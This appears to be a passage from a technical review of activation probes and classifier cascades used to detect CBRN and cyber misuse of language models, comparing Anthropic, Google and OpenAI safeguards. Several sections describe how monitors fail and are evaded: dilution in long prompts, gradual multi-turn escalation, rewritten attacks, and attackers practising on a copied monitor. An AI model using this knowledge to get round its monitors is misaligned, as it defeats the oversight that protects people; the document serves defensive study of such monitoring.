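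The probes reached a mean AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 0.91. The curve shows the share of high-stakes cases caught at each false positive rate as the threshold changes, and a larger area under it means a better monitor. But the measure covers every possible threshold, including many that no developer would use. A monitor that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, and everything after that, would have an AUROC of 0.99 but would be useless as a filter that may block only one harmless conversation in a thousand.

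McKenzie and colleagues found the same gap. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested as a monitor. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work as the only monitor if false alarms directly affected users. For similar reasons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the low rates.

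Some words could mislead McKenzie and colleagues' probe. It wrongly rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also wrongly rated a request for "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. Adding even 32 examples of the kind of text the probe would monitor improved its performance, so developers may be able to correct some of these mistakes with a small amount of real data.

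### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

Training labels usually apply to a whole exchange, but a streaming probe has to score the exchange before it is complete. For much of that time, a conversation that later turns harmful may be harmless.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with two conversations that begin with the same harmless text. Conversation A then becomes harmful and conversation B does not, so the label is 1 for all of A and 0 for all of B. Because attention doesn't reach later tokens, the model's activations are the same throughout the shared beginning, and the probe must give both conversations the same scores there.

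Standard training compares the probe's probability *p* at each token with the label, using a penalty called binary cross-entropy, which is −log *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0. The shared beginning has one label of each kind, so its average penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.5. The probe would learn to rate harmless text as 50% likely to be harmful.

The researchers solved this by giving the tokens different weights. With ℓ for the penalty, *y* for the label and *σ* for the sigmoid function, the total loss for an exchange is

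*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*)

The weights add up to 1, and the tokens with the highest smoothed scores get most of the weight. The temperature *τ* controls how uneven the weights are. At very low temperatures only the highest score counts, and at very high ones all tokens count equally. The researchers used *τ* = 1. They left out the first 15 tokens of each exchange, which lack a full window of scores, unless the exchange was shorter than the window.

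The effect is easiest to see with four invented smoothed scores per conversation, the first three of which come from the shared beginning:

| Conversation and result | Smoothed scores | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harm detected at the end | −4, −4, −4, 4 | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| A, harm missed | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| B, no alarm | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
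| B, false alarm at the end | −4, −4, −4, 4 | 1.02 | 4.01 |

In the first row, the probe does exactly what the developer wants, but equal weights still penalize it heavily for scoring the beginning as harmless. Softmax weights almost eliminate this penalty. In the last row, they put nearly all the weight on the false alarm, which fits how the filter works in use, because one false alarm is enough to block the rest of a harmless reply. In a reply of several hundred tokens, equal weights would dilute the penalty for a brief false alarm much further.

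The weights have to depend on the score's sign as well as its size. A rule that gave more weight to every confident score would weight −4 and 4 equally, and would penalize the probe for correctly scoring the beginning of conversation A as harmless.

McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe is similar, but it uses the softmax to combine the token scores into one prediction for the whole text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the softmax only to weight the penalties during training, so their finished probe still gives a separate score at every token.

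The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of the exchanges they had for their other classifiers, and found that more examples did not improve it. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 supplied soft labels, which are probabilities instead of 0 or 1. The 0-or-1 labels from their synthetic data worked about equally well.

The team also found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them, which is unsurprising given the amount of data. In a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, storing every layer's activations at two bytes per number would take about 670 kilobytes per token, or roughly 13 gigabytes for an exchange of 20,000 tokens. Each probe needs so little computation that the researchers could train several versions at once on the same recomputed activations.

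### How well the probe detected attacks

To test the method, the researchers trained a probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get harmful information about CBRN weapons, with the data limited to 20,000 tokens of context. No exchanges from these red-teamers were used in training. Language models graded the replies for harmful detail, and extra filters removed refusals. An attack counted as successful if it produced a harmful reply that the probe never flagged.

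The attack success rate was about 1.4%. The probe did better than a separate classifier about one third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, when all three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so scientists could be refused more often despite equal refusal rates on general conversation.

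The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

| Part of the method | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and softmax weighting | Neither, either one, or both | Worst with neither, better with either, best with both |
| Layers | All layers or fewer | More attacks succeeded with fewer layers |
| Window length | Different numbers of tokens | Best at around 16; no smoothing and very long windows were both worse |
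| Loss | The softmax-weighted loss or two versions based on the highest score so far | Softmax weighting worked best |

One of the two alternative losses was the gradual shift used to train the original output classifier. The other used the highest score from the start, which can make training difficult because each exchange then provides a learning signal from only one token.

It is less clear why using all the layers helped so much. Alain and Bengio found that deeper layers separated the classes better, but McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes remained about equally good up to the last layer. The best layer may therefore depend on the model and the task, and a developer whose probe uses all the layers does not have to choose one. Different layers may also contain different evidence, which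 the probe can combine.

The attack success rate would probably be higher than 1.4% in deployment. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The test also counted an attack as blocked if a flag appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the user would already have read something harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the success rate. Another way to evaluate a streaming monitor is to record where its score first crosses the threshold. *TRACE* divides the position of that token by the length of the reply, so a flag at token 50 of a 200-token reply has a relative position of 0.25. This does not measure how much of the harmful content came before the flag.

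### Operations per token

A probe needs about one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. If it reads a vector of *d* numbers from each of a model's *L* layers, it needs roughly 2*Ld* operations per token. A separate language model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token, because each token passes through the whole model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the computation needed for an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B with that needed to run Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier. They calculated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, based on 46 layers and a width of 4,096 for the larger model, while the small model needs about 8 billion. These dimensions do not match Google's own description. Ji lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, and McKenzie and colleagues use the same numbers.

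| | Layers | Width | Probe operations per token | Times cheaper than Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 46 | 4,096 | 377,000 | 21,000 |
| With Google's dimensions | 62 | 5,376 | 667,000 | 12,000 |

The correction almost doubles the probe's computation, to 667,000 operations per token. This still adds only about 0.001% to the roughly 54 billion operations that Gemma 3 27B needs for each token.

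Both calculations assume that obtaining the activations adds no work. This is reasonable for arithmetic, since the model computes them anyway. But the system still has to read them out of every layer while the model is running, and a count of operations leaves out the time spent moving data. The probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study read only one layer, so it would have less data to move. With the extra data, the all-layer probe let fewer attacks through.

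Probes also take so little compute that a system can run them on every token, without first picking out suspicious conversations. Anthropic's production system runs one this way and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, as a later section describes.

### A probe depends on its model

A developer needs access to a model's activations to use a probe. The company that runs a closed model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. A business that uses a closed model through an ordinary API receives only text, so it can add its own input and output classifiers but can't fit a probe unless the provider shares the activations.

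Each probe is also fitted to the activations of one model. A weight for the 1,000th number in layer 20 is only useful if that number plays a similar role in the model that the probe monitors. A model with a different width or number of layers would produce a list of the wrong length for an all-layer probe. Anthropic therefore used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments above, but from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the system that protects Sonnet 4.5.

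A new version of the same model may not need a completely new probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained single-layer probes to detect harmful requests in four open base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, both derived from that probe's base model.

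In each model, he drew a line from the average activations for safe prompts to the average for unsafe prompts. In the derived models, this line had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, which would be expected to weaken the probe's signal. But the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts of the kind used in training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set, so unsafe prompts still tended to score higher than safe ones.

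AUC measures only this ranking. If all the scores rose by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would flag more harmless users. A developer who reused a probe would therefore still have to check the threshold on the new model. Tsatsos tested his probes on single prompts, not on conversations or replies. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in the separate set, which had been chosen because they sounded harmful. He concluded that the probes responded partly to the appearance of harm.

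## Where probes fail: long contexts, gradual escalation and adaptive attackers

Tsatsos's tests used single prompts, but the inputs to a deployed probe can be far longer than its training examples, and some users will try to evade it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published a detailed account of these problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how the team built probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings when it added probes to public versions of Gemini.

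### Google's test for cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because requests for help with an attack closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. They also have something in common with ordinary programming requests. The researchers tested their probes on nine sets of inputs, four harmless and five harmful:

| Test set | What it contains | Test cases | Similar examples in training? |
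|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Short programming requests | 33,132 | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | For example, how a well-known data breach happened | 149 (inferred) | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Several turns that never become malicious | 61 (inferred) | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts | Programming requests combined with whole codebases, over 900,000 tokens on average | 812 | No |
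| Short attacks | Direct requests for help with a cyberattack | 431 (inferred) | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that begin harmlessly and become explicitly malicious | 259 (inferred) | Yes, but only 41 |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests combined with large amounts of code | 231 (inferred) | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by publicly known methods | 17,108 | No |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that a language model has reworded | 431 | No |

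The inferred sizes come from the published percentages. For example, every false alarm rate for the harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, and 61 and 259 add up to the 320 multi-turn test cases in the paper's appendix.

The probes read activations from one layer in the middle of the model. They classified only the input, including any earlier turns, so the results do not show whether a probe could stop a harmful reply midway. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that read every layer, such as Anthropic's.

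To choose each probe's threshold, they minimized a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data:

weighted error = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · errorᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

The weight *w* was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare.

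Google first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it when the probes missed too many. With the original weights, the probe design it eventually selected missed 39.38% of multi-turn attacks and 69.61% of rewritten attacks. With the final weights, the same design missed 26.25% and 42.46%. The miss rates below therefore depend partly on how many false alarms Google was willing to accept.

The ranking of classifiers uses the same weighted error on the test data, but putting the nine published rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash into the formula gives about 3.1%, not the reported 2.04%. The separate error rates are therefore a better guide than the ranking.

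### How a long text hides a short attack

The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose that a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores +8 per token, all other text scores −2, and the system flags any average above 0. In a message of 50 tokens, the average is

(20 × 8 − 30 × 2) / 50 = 2

and the system flags the message. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same passage gives

(20 × 8 − 99,980 × 2) / 100,000 = −1.998

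which is almost the same as the −2 of a prompt with no attack in it. This effect is known as dilution. Google's averaging probe missed 13.69% of the short attacks but 99.13% of the long ones.

Using the highest score instead of the average prevents dilution, because the highest score stays at 8 however much harmless text surrounds the passage. But each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm, as in a long reply. If one harmless token in a million crossed the threshold, and the tokens were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 59% of the time.

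Kramár and colleagues looked for designs between these two extremes. In three of them, a small neural network first transforms the activations at each token *j* into a shorter vector *y*ⱼ. The probe has several "heads", and each head *h* uses its own learned weights *v*ₕ to turn *y*ⱼ into a score.

An attention probe also has weights *q*ₕ, which determine how much each token matters:

*f* = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) ]

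This is still an average over the whole input, but important tokens count more, so it takes a longer prompt to dilute a harmful passage. In the example above, suppose each of the 20 harmful tokens has about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful passage then gets 75% of the total weight, and the result is about 5.5. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it gets only 3%, and the result is −1.7.

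The same problem shows up in the method Google gives for updating an attention probe one token at a time. If *A* is a head's current average and *s* is the score of the newest token, then

*A*(new) = *A*(old) + *β* · (*s* − *A*(old))

where *β* is the newest token's share of all the weight so far. The method is cheap because each head needs to store only two numbers. However, *β* tends to shrink as the input grows, so later tokens have less and less effect.

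The MultiMax probe removes the average and adds up the highest score from each head:

*f* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

This prevents dilution, but a single stray token can raise a head's result.

The "max of rolling means" probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For one head, with *α*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ),

*m*ₜ = Σⱼ *α*ⱼ (*v* · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ, where *j* runs from *t* − 9 to *t*, and *f* = maxₜ *m*ₜ

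The harmful passage is now weighed against at most nine neighbouring tokens instead of the whole prompt, and a stray high score usually has to outweigh the scores around it. Google chose this design for its further experiments.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
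| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Max of rolling means (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. This contradicts their statement at one point that the probe causes too many false alarms on long inputs.

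Text classifiers can have trouble with long inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55.41% of the long attacks.

Training an attention probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory, so the system has to keep moving them in and out. The selected probe did nearly as well without any long training examples.

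The team also searched about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. Early on, it found a design very similar to MultiMax. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. But the search used some long prompts to compare candidates, so this design benefited indirectly from long examples.

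Because results varied with the random starting values, the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. In simulated repeats of this procedure, the selected design had a lower test error than the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but a lower test error than the final AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The experiment therefore supports limiting how far a probe averages but does not identify a single best design.

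These results may not apply directly to Anthropic's streaming probe, which uses a moving average over roughly the latest 16 tokens. But Anthropic tested that probe only up to 20,000 tokens, and Google's long prompts were more than 40 times as long.

### Conversations that gradually become harmful

Multi-turn attacks were harder for Google's probes than long prompts:

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
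|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Max of rolling means (selected) | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The two linear probes were trained in the same way and differed only in how they combined the token scores and in their thresholds. Averaging dilutes the malicious turns at the end with the harmless ones at the beginning. The highest moving average responds to any alarming stretch of text, and a legitimate conversation about security can contain many.

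The selected probe missed 68 of the 259 attacks, almost twice as many as the 35 missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It raised fewer false alarms, 7 compared with 12, but this advantage is less certain because the test included only 61 conversations. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson method) for the false alarm rates overlap considerably, running from about 6% to 22% for the probe and from 12% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

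The probes probably miss multi-turn attacks partly because only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind. Training on long prompts alone did not help much, since the attention probe trained on them still missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks.

Real attacks may be harder to detect than those in Google's test, which a model generated and which all eventually became explicitly malicious. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, and notes that skilled people use the flow of a conversation in ways that automated single-turn attacks do not reproduce. Google's test also leaves out decomposition. Real attackers may also adapt to the detector, and Hu and colleagues list robustness against this as future work for their text-based detector.

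### Repeated checks on agents

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks an agent many times during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how quickly this happens. If each check has a false alarm rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, 10 checks have a 40.1% chance of interrupting a harmless task, and 20 checks have a 64.2% chance. If the checks are not independent, the chance for 10 checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A developer therefore can't calculate the false alarm rate per task from the rate per check alone and has to measure it separately.

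Gao tested how well probes predict whether an agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in the output of its tools. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a single alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case.

The probe with the best AUROC (0.922) detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when Gao set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. Another probe's threshold suited the calibration data but not the test data, where it raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases instead of the intended 10%. The test was small, with two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

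Probes did better in two of Gao's other tests, which used single prompts. Combined with text-based features, they caught 64% of high-stakes messages and 72% of requests that the model would later refuse, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Detection would look much better than this if judged by the AUROCs alone, which were 0.957 and 0.935.

A developer also needs enough harmless examples to set a reliable threshold. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most *a*, the number of independent harmless cases must be at least

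log(0.05) / log(1 − *a*)

For a 5% rate, the formula gives 59 cases, with the threshold set at the highest score among them. A set the size of Google's 61 harmless security conversations would barely be enough. For the 0.1% rate at which Anthropic compared its classifiers, the formula gives 2,995 cases. These numbers apply only if the calibration examples resemble deployment traffic, which they did not in Gao's agent test.

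### Intent or surface patterns

A probe may fail on new kinds of input because it never learned to recognise harmful intent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the final token's activations in several open models. The probes classified over 98% of prompts correctly when test and training prompts came from the same sources, but their accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4%.

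To find out why, the researchers replaced the harmful content of the test prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also paraphrased them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how the harmful prompts were phrased. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was also at least 84% accurate on the original data.

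This shortcut was possible because the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, which differed in style as well as content. The experiment shows only that probes can learn style.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used a stricter test with pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. The main test had 70 pairs. Probes for five open models had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the usual kind of data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for one version of Llama 3.1 8B, which its publisher had modified to weaken refusals, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

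Within a pair, the harmful request usually had the higher score. But a filter needs one threshold for all topics, so this isn't enough. Suppose the harmful request scores 3 and the harmless one scores 1 on one topic, while on another they score 7 and 5. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the 3 also blocks the 5.

When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes could make the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but probes trained on broad data had not learned to use it. This is a good reason to include hard negatives (harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones) in the training data. Even so, a request from an authorised security tester may be identical to one from an attacker, and a probe cannot verify who is asking.

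The amount of training data also seems to matter. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors on harmful requests that sounded harmless and harmless requests that sounded harmful. The models themselves refused 32% of the harmful requests and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false alarm rate, a monitor called Latent Guard caught only 23% of the harmful requests. With 500 training examples per class, activation probes were also slightly worse than a text-only classifier. With 2,000 per class, a probe did better than the text classifier on misleadingly framed requests in all 15 models.

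Changing the input can also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, which the system then removes before the model replies. They tested each probe on a collection of prompts left out of its training data. The instruction raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points, and most of the attention and MultiMax probes they tried also improved.

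Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking whether the message was malicious, though naming the real categories helped somewhat at very low false alarm rates. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probes detect real harmfulness.

Probes sometimes fail on new data, but those that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic examples generalized well to real-world datasets. Overall, the evidence suggests that a probe can learn more than surface patterns if those patterns do not reliably predict the labels in its training data. High accuracy on data from the same source as the training set does not show that a probe has learned more than surface patterns.

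### Whether probes resist adaptive attackers

Researchers disagree about how well probes work against people trying to evade them. Anthropic argues that an attacker can write inputs that manipulate Claude's final output, but that its internal representations are "much harder to manipulate". This is plausible, since a model has to represent a disguised question's real meaning to answer it well.

Anthropic reports that red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in over 1,700 hours of testing its production system. That system combines a probe with a larger classifier, so the result does not show how well the probe alone would resist attacks.

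Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that preventing such attacks is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Google's results offer some support to both sides:

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Max of rolling means (selected) | 2.41% | 42.46% |
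| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The selected probe was better than both text classifiers at detecting known jailbreaks, but worse at detecting rewritten attacks. Many known jailbreaks add text to a request or transform it in a fixed way, which may leave its meaning easy to recognise in the activations. The rewritten attacks changed the request itself. A grading model checked that the rewritten attacks were still harmful by comparing the replies with those of a Gemini model without safety training.

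A determined attacker might do better than these rewritten attacks, because the attacking model had only one try at each request in the final test set. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single try from 20% to 26%. In a separate experiment, they let the attacking model learn from its earlier failures, but this worked no better than making the same number of fresh attempts.

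*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) tested attackers who had much more information. It compared an activation probe with two text classifiers, all set to a 1% false positive rate. Against four families of attacks that did not adapt to the monitor, the probe missed 33% to 86% of harmful replies. It did better than both text classifiers on two families, worse than both on one, and ranked between them on the fourth. Attackers who could practise on a copy of the monitor evaded each of the three monitors at least 79% of the time.

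The disagreement depends largely on what the attacker has access to. Anyone can download an open model and, if the monitor is public too, test attacks privately until one succeeds. An attacker who targets Claude or Gemini has neither the model's activations nor the probe's weights, but can see which attempts failed if a filter blocks the replies. Aremu and colleagues assumed attackers who knew more than this but got no feedback from the monitor. The 79% is therefore good evidence that a probe is weak once an attacker can copy it, but it is not an estimate of how often attacks on a closed system would succeed.

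Aremu and colleagues propose a defence that makes the monitor harder to copy. The provider chooses a secret random direction in the model's activations, then fine-tunes the model so that harmful replies produce activations close to that direction and harmless replies produce activations far from it. An attacker can build a similar monitor with a different direction, but attacks that work on the copy often fail against the original.

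This more than halved the success of adaptive attacks and slightly reduced the model's performance on other tasks. The monitor still missed 34% to 68% of harmful replies from attackers who did not adapt. The secret direction also stays the same from one request to the next. Kramár and colleagues warn against a filter that decides at random how to treat each request, because an attacker could resend the same request until it got through.

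## Combining a cheap probe with a larger classifier: computation and delay

Probes make too many mistakes to be the sole basis for blocking users, but they need little enough computation to run on all traffic. A developer can use a probe to choose which conversations to pass to a larger classifier. This arrangement is called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues trace it to Viola and Jones's 2001 object-detection system, in which a first layer that needed little computation quickly dismissed most candidates.

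The first stage of a cascade can be allowed far more false alarms than a filter that blocks replies, because each one only adds some computation. The probes McKenzie and colleagues tested missed most high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, but caught substantially more at rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be too high if every flag blocked a user, but they may be acceptable in a first stage.

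Attacks the first stage misses are more serious than its false alarms, because the second stage never checks them. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second stage stops 95% of those, the cascade stops 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of attacks. Even a perfect second stage could not stop more than 98%. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept the extra computation in the second.

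### Three designs

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each described a cascade, but the companies differ in what they use the first stage to detect and how much they trust it.

| | First stage | What the second stage reads | How the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A probe on the whole exchange | Exchanges that score above one threshold | A weighted average of both scores |
| Google | A probe on the input | Inputs that score between two thresholds | The probe decides clear cases, and a language model decides the rest |
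| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | A topic classifier | Everything about cybersecurity | The second-stage model decides |

Anthropic's version protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain that the probe scores each exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

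*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

The larger classifier can override a positive score from the probe only if its own score is negative enough. The paper does not give the real threshold, but suppose that the system stops a reply when the final score is above 0. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, and the reply continues. If the classifier's score is −2 instead, the final score is 0.75, and the system stops the reply, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

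Google's design has two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂. The system treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is at or below *τ*₁ and as an attack if it is at or above *τ*₂. It sends inputs with scores in between to a Gemini model, whose classification replaces the probe's. The upper threshold avoids calls to the larger model for high-scoring inputs, but the system then blocks harmless users whose inputs score that high without the larger model checking them. It probably avoids few calls on live traffic, where few inputs have very high scores. Kramár and colleagues tested this design on stored inputs. They report that Google uses probes in Gemini, but not whether it uses them in this arrangement.

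OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a fast first-stage classifier that checks only whether content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a "safety reasoner" classifies the model's response using a list of cyber threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI had used the same arrangement for biology. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes the first tier as a topical classifier that checks whether content is related to biology.

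A topic classifier doesn't have to distinguish attackers from defenders, which is difficult for probes. An attacker who wants to avoid the second stage has to disguise the subject of the request, not just its purpose. But every legitimate question on the subject also goes to the second stage, which uses more computation. For a programming assistant, that could be a large share of the traffic.

OpenAI has since added classifiers that read activations. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company introduced them with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse and built on them for that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra. It does not say whether they replaced the topic classifier or work alongside it.

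Evidence on the robustness of OpenAI's design is mixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards and reports that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external tests. The institute could not check that version because the one it received had a configuration problem. Its test also covered the model's own refusals, so the result does not show which part failed.

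### How much computation a cascade saves

The average cost of a cascade is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *e* the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Anthropic built two cascades. The first used a small language model, about one third the size of the second-stage classifier, to screen all traffic. The second used a probe instead. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, the costs are:

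| System | Calculation | Units | Published cost, relative to Anthropic's older safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier reads everything | 1 | 1 | – |
| Small classifier first, 10% escalated | 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 | 0.433 | 27.8% |
| Probe first, 5.5% escalated | about 0 + 0.055 × 1 | 0.055 | 3.5% |

The probe version uses about one eighth as much computation as the version with two classifiers, whether calculated from the units or the published percentages. Most of the reduction comes from removing the small classifier, which accounted for 77% of the two-classifier version's computation. The lower escalation rate contributes only 0.045 of the 0.378 units saved.

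The new safeguard uses 3.5% as much computation as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' version of the older one, which has separate input and output classifiers. The 3.5% is not a share of the computation needed to run Claude. Sharma and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the original system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model it protected. If the older safeguard in this comparison had the same overhead, the new one would add about 0.8%. The two versions of the older safeguard used different models, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

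The paper also reports that the probe system uses over 40 times less compute than the first exchange classifier, whose relative compute use was 150%. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction. By the arithmetic above, running the newer second-stage classifier on all traffic would bring relative compute use to about 64%. The newer model and a more efficient pipeline would therefore reduce compute by a factor of 2.3, screening with a small classifier by another 2.3, and replacing that classifier with a probe by a further 7.9. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues credit the updated classifier with a threefold reduction, which does not quite fit their other figures.

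The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. They may well be longer, since each additional token is another chance for the probe's score to cross the threshold. If they were twice as long on average, the second stage would require about 0.11 units instead of 0.055.

The developer can also trade computation against protection by moving the threshold. In a test on stored red-teaming exchanges, a probe followed by the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than that classifier alone, with one hundredth of the computation. The production system escalates 5.5% of traffic, so it uses about one eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on everything. The smaller saving may mean that Anthropic chose a more cautious threshold for real use.

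### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Anthropic's cascade uses the probe to select exchanges for the larger classifier. It also includes the probe's score in the final decision, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose that two classifiers are equally accurate and their errors have the same variance *σ*². If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, the variance of the error in their average score is

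*σ*² · (1 + *ρ*) / 2

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and leaves it unchanged when they are identical (*ρ* = 1). In an invented example, each classifier gives attacks an average score of 2, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2, and the system blocks anything above 0.

| Correlation between errors | Attacks missed by the average |
|---|---|
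| 1 | 15.9% |
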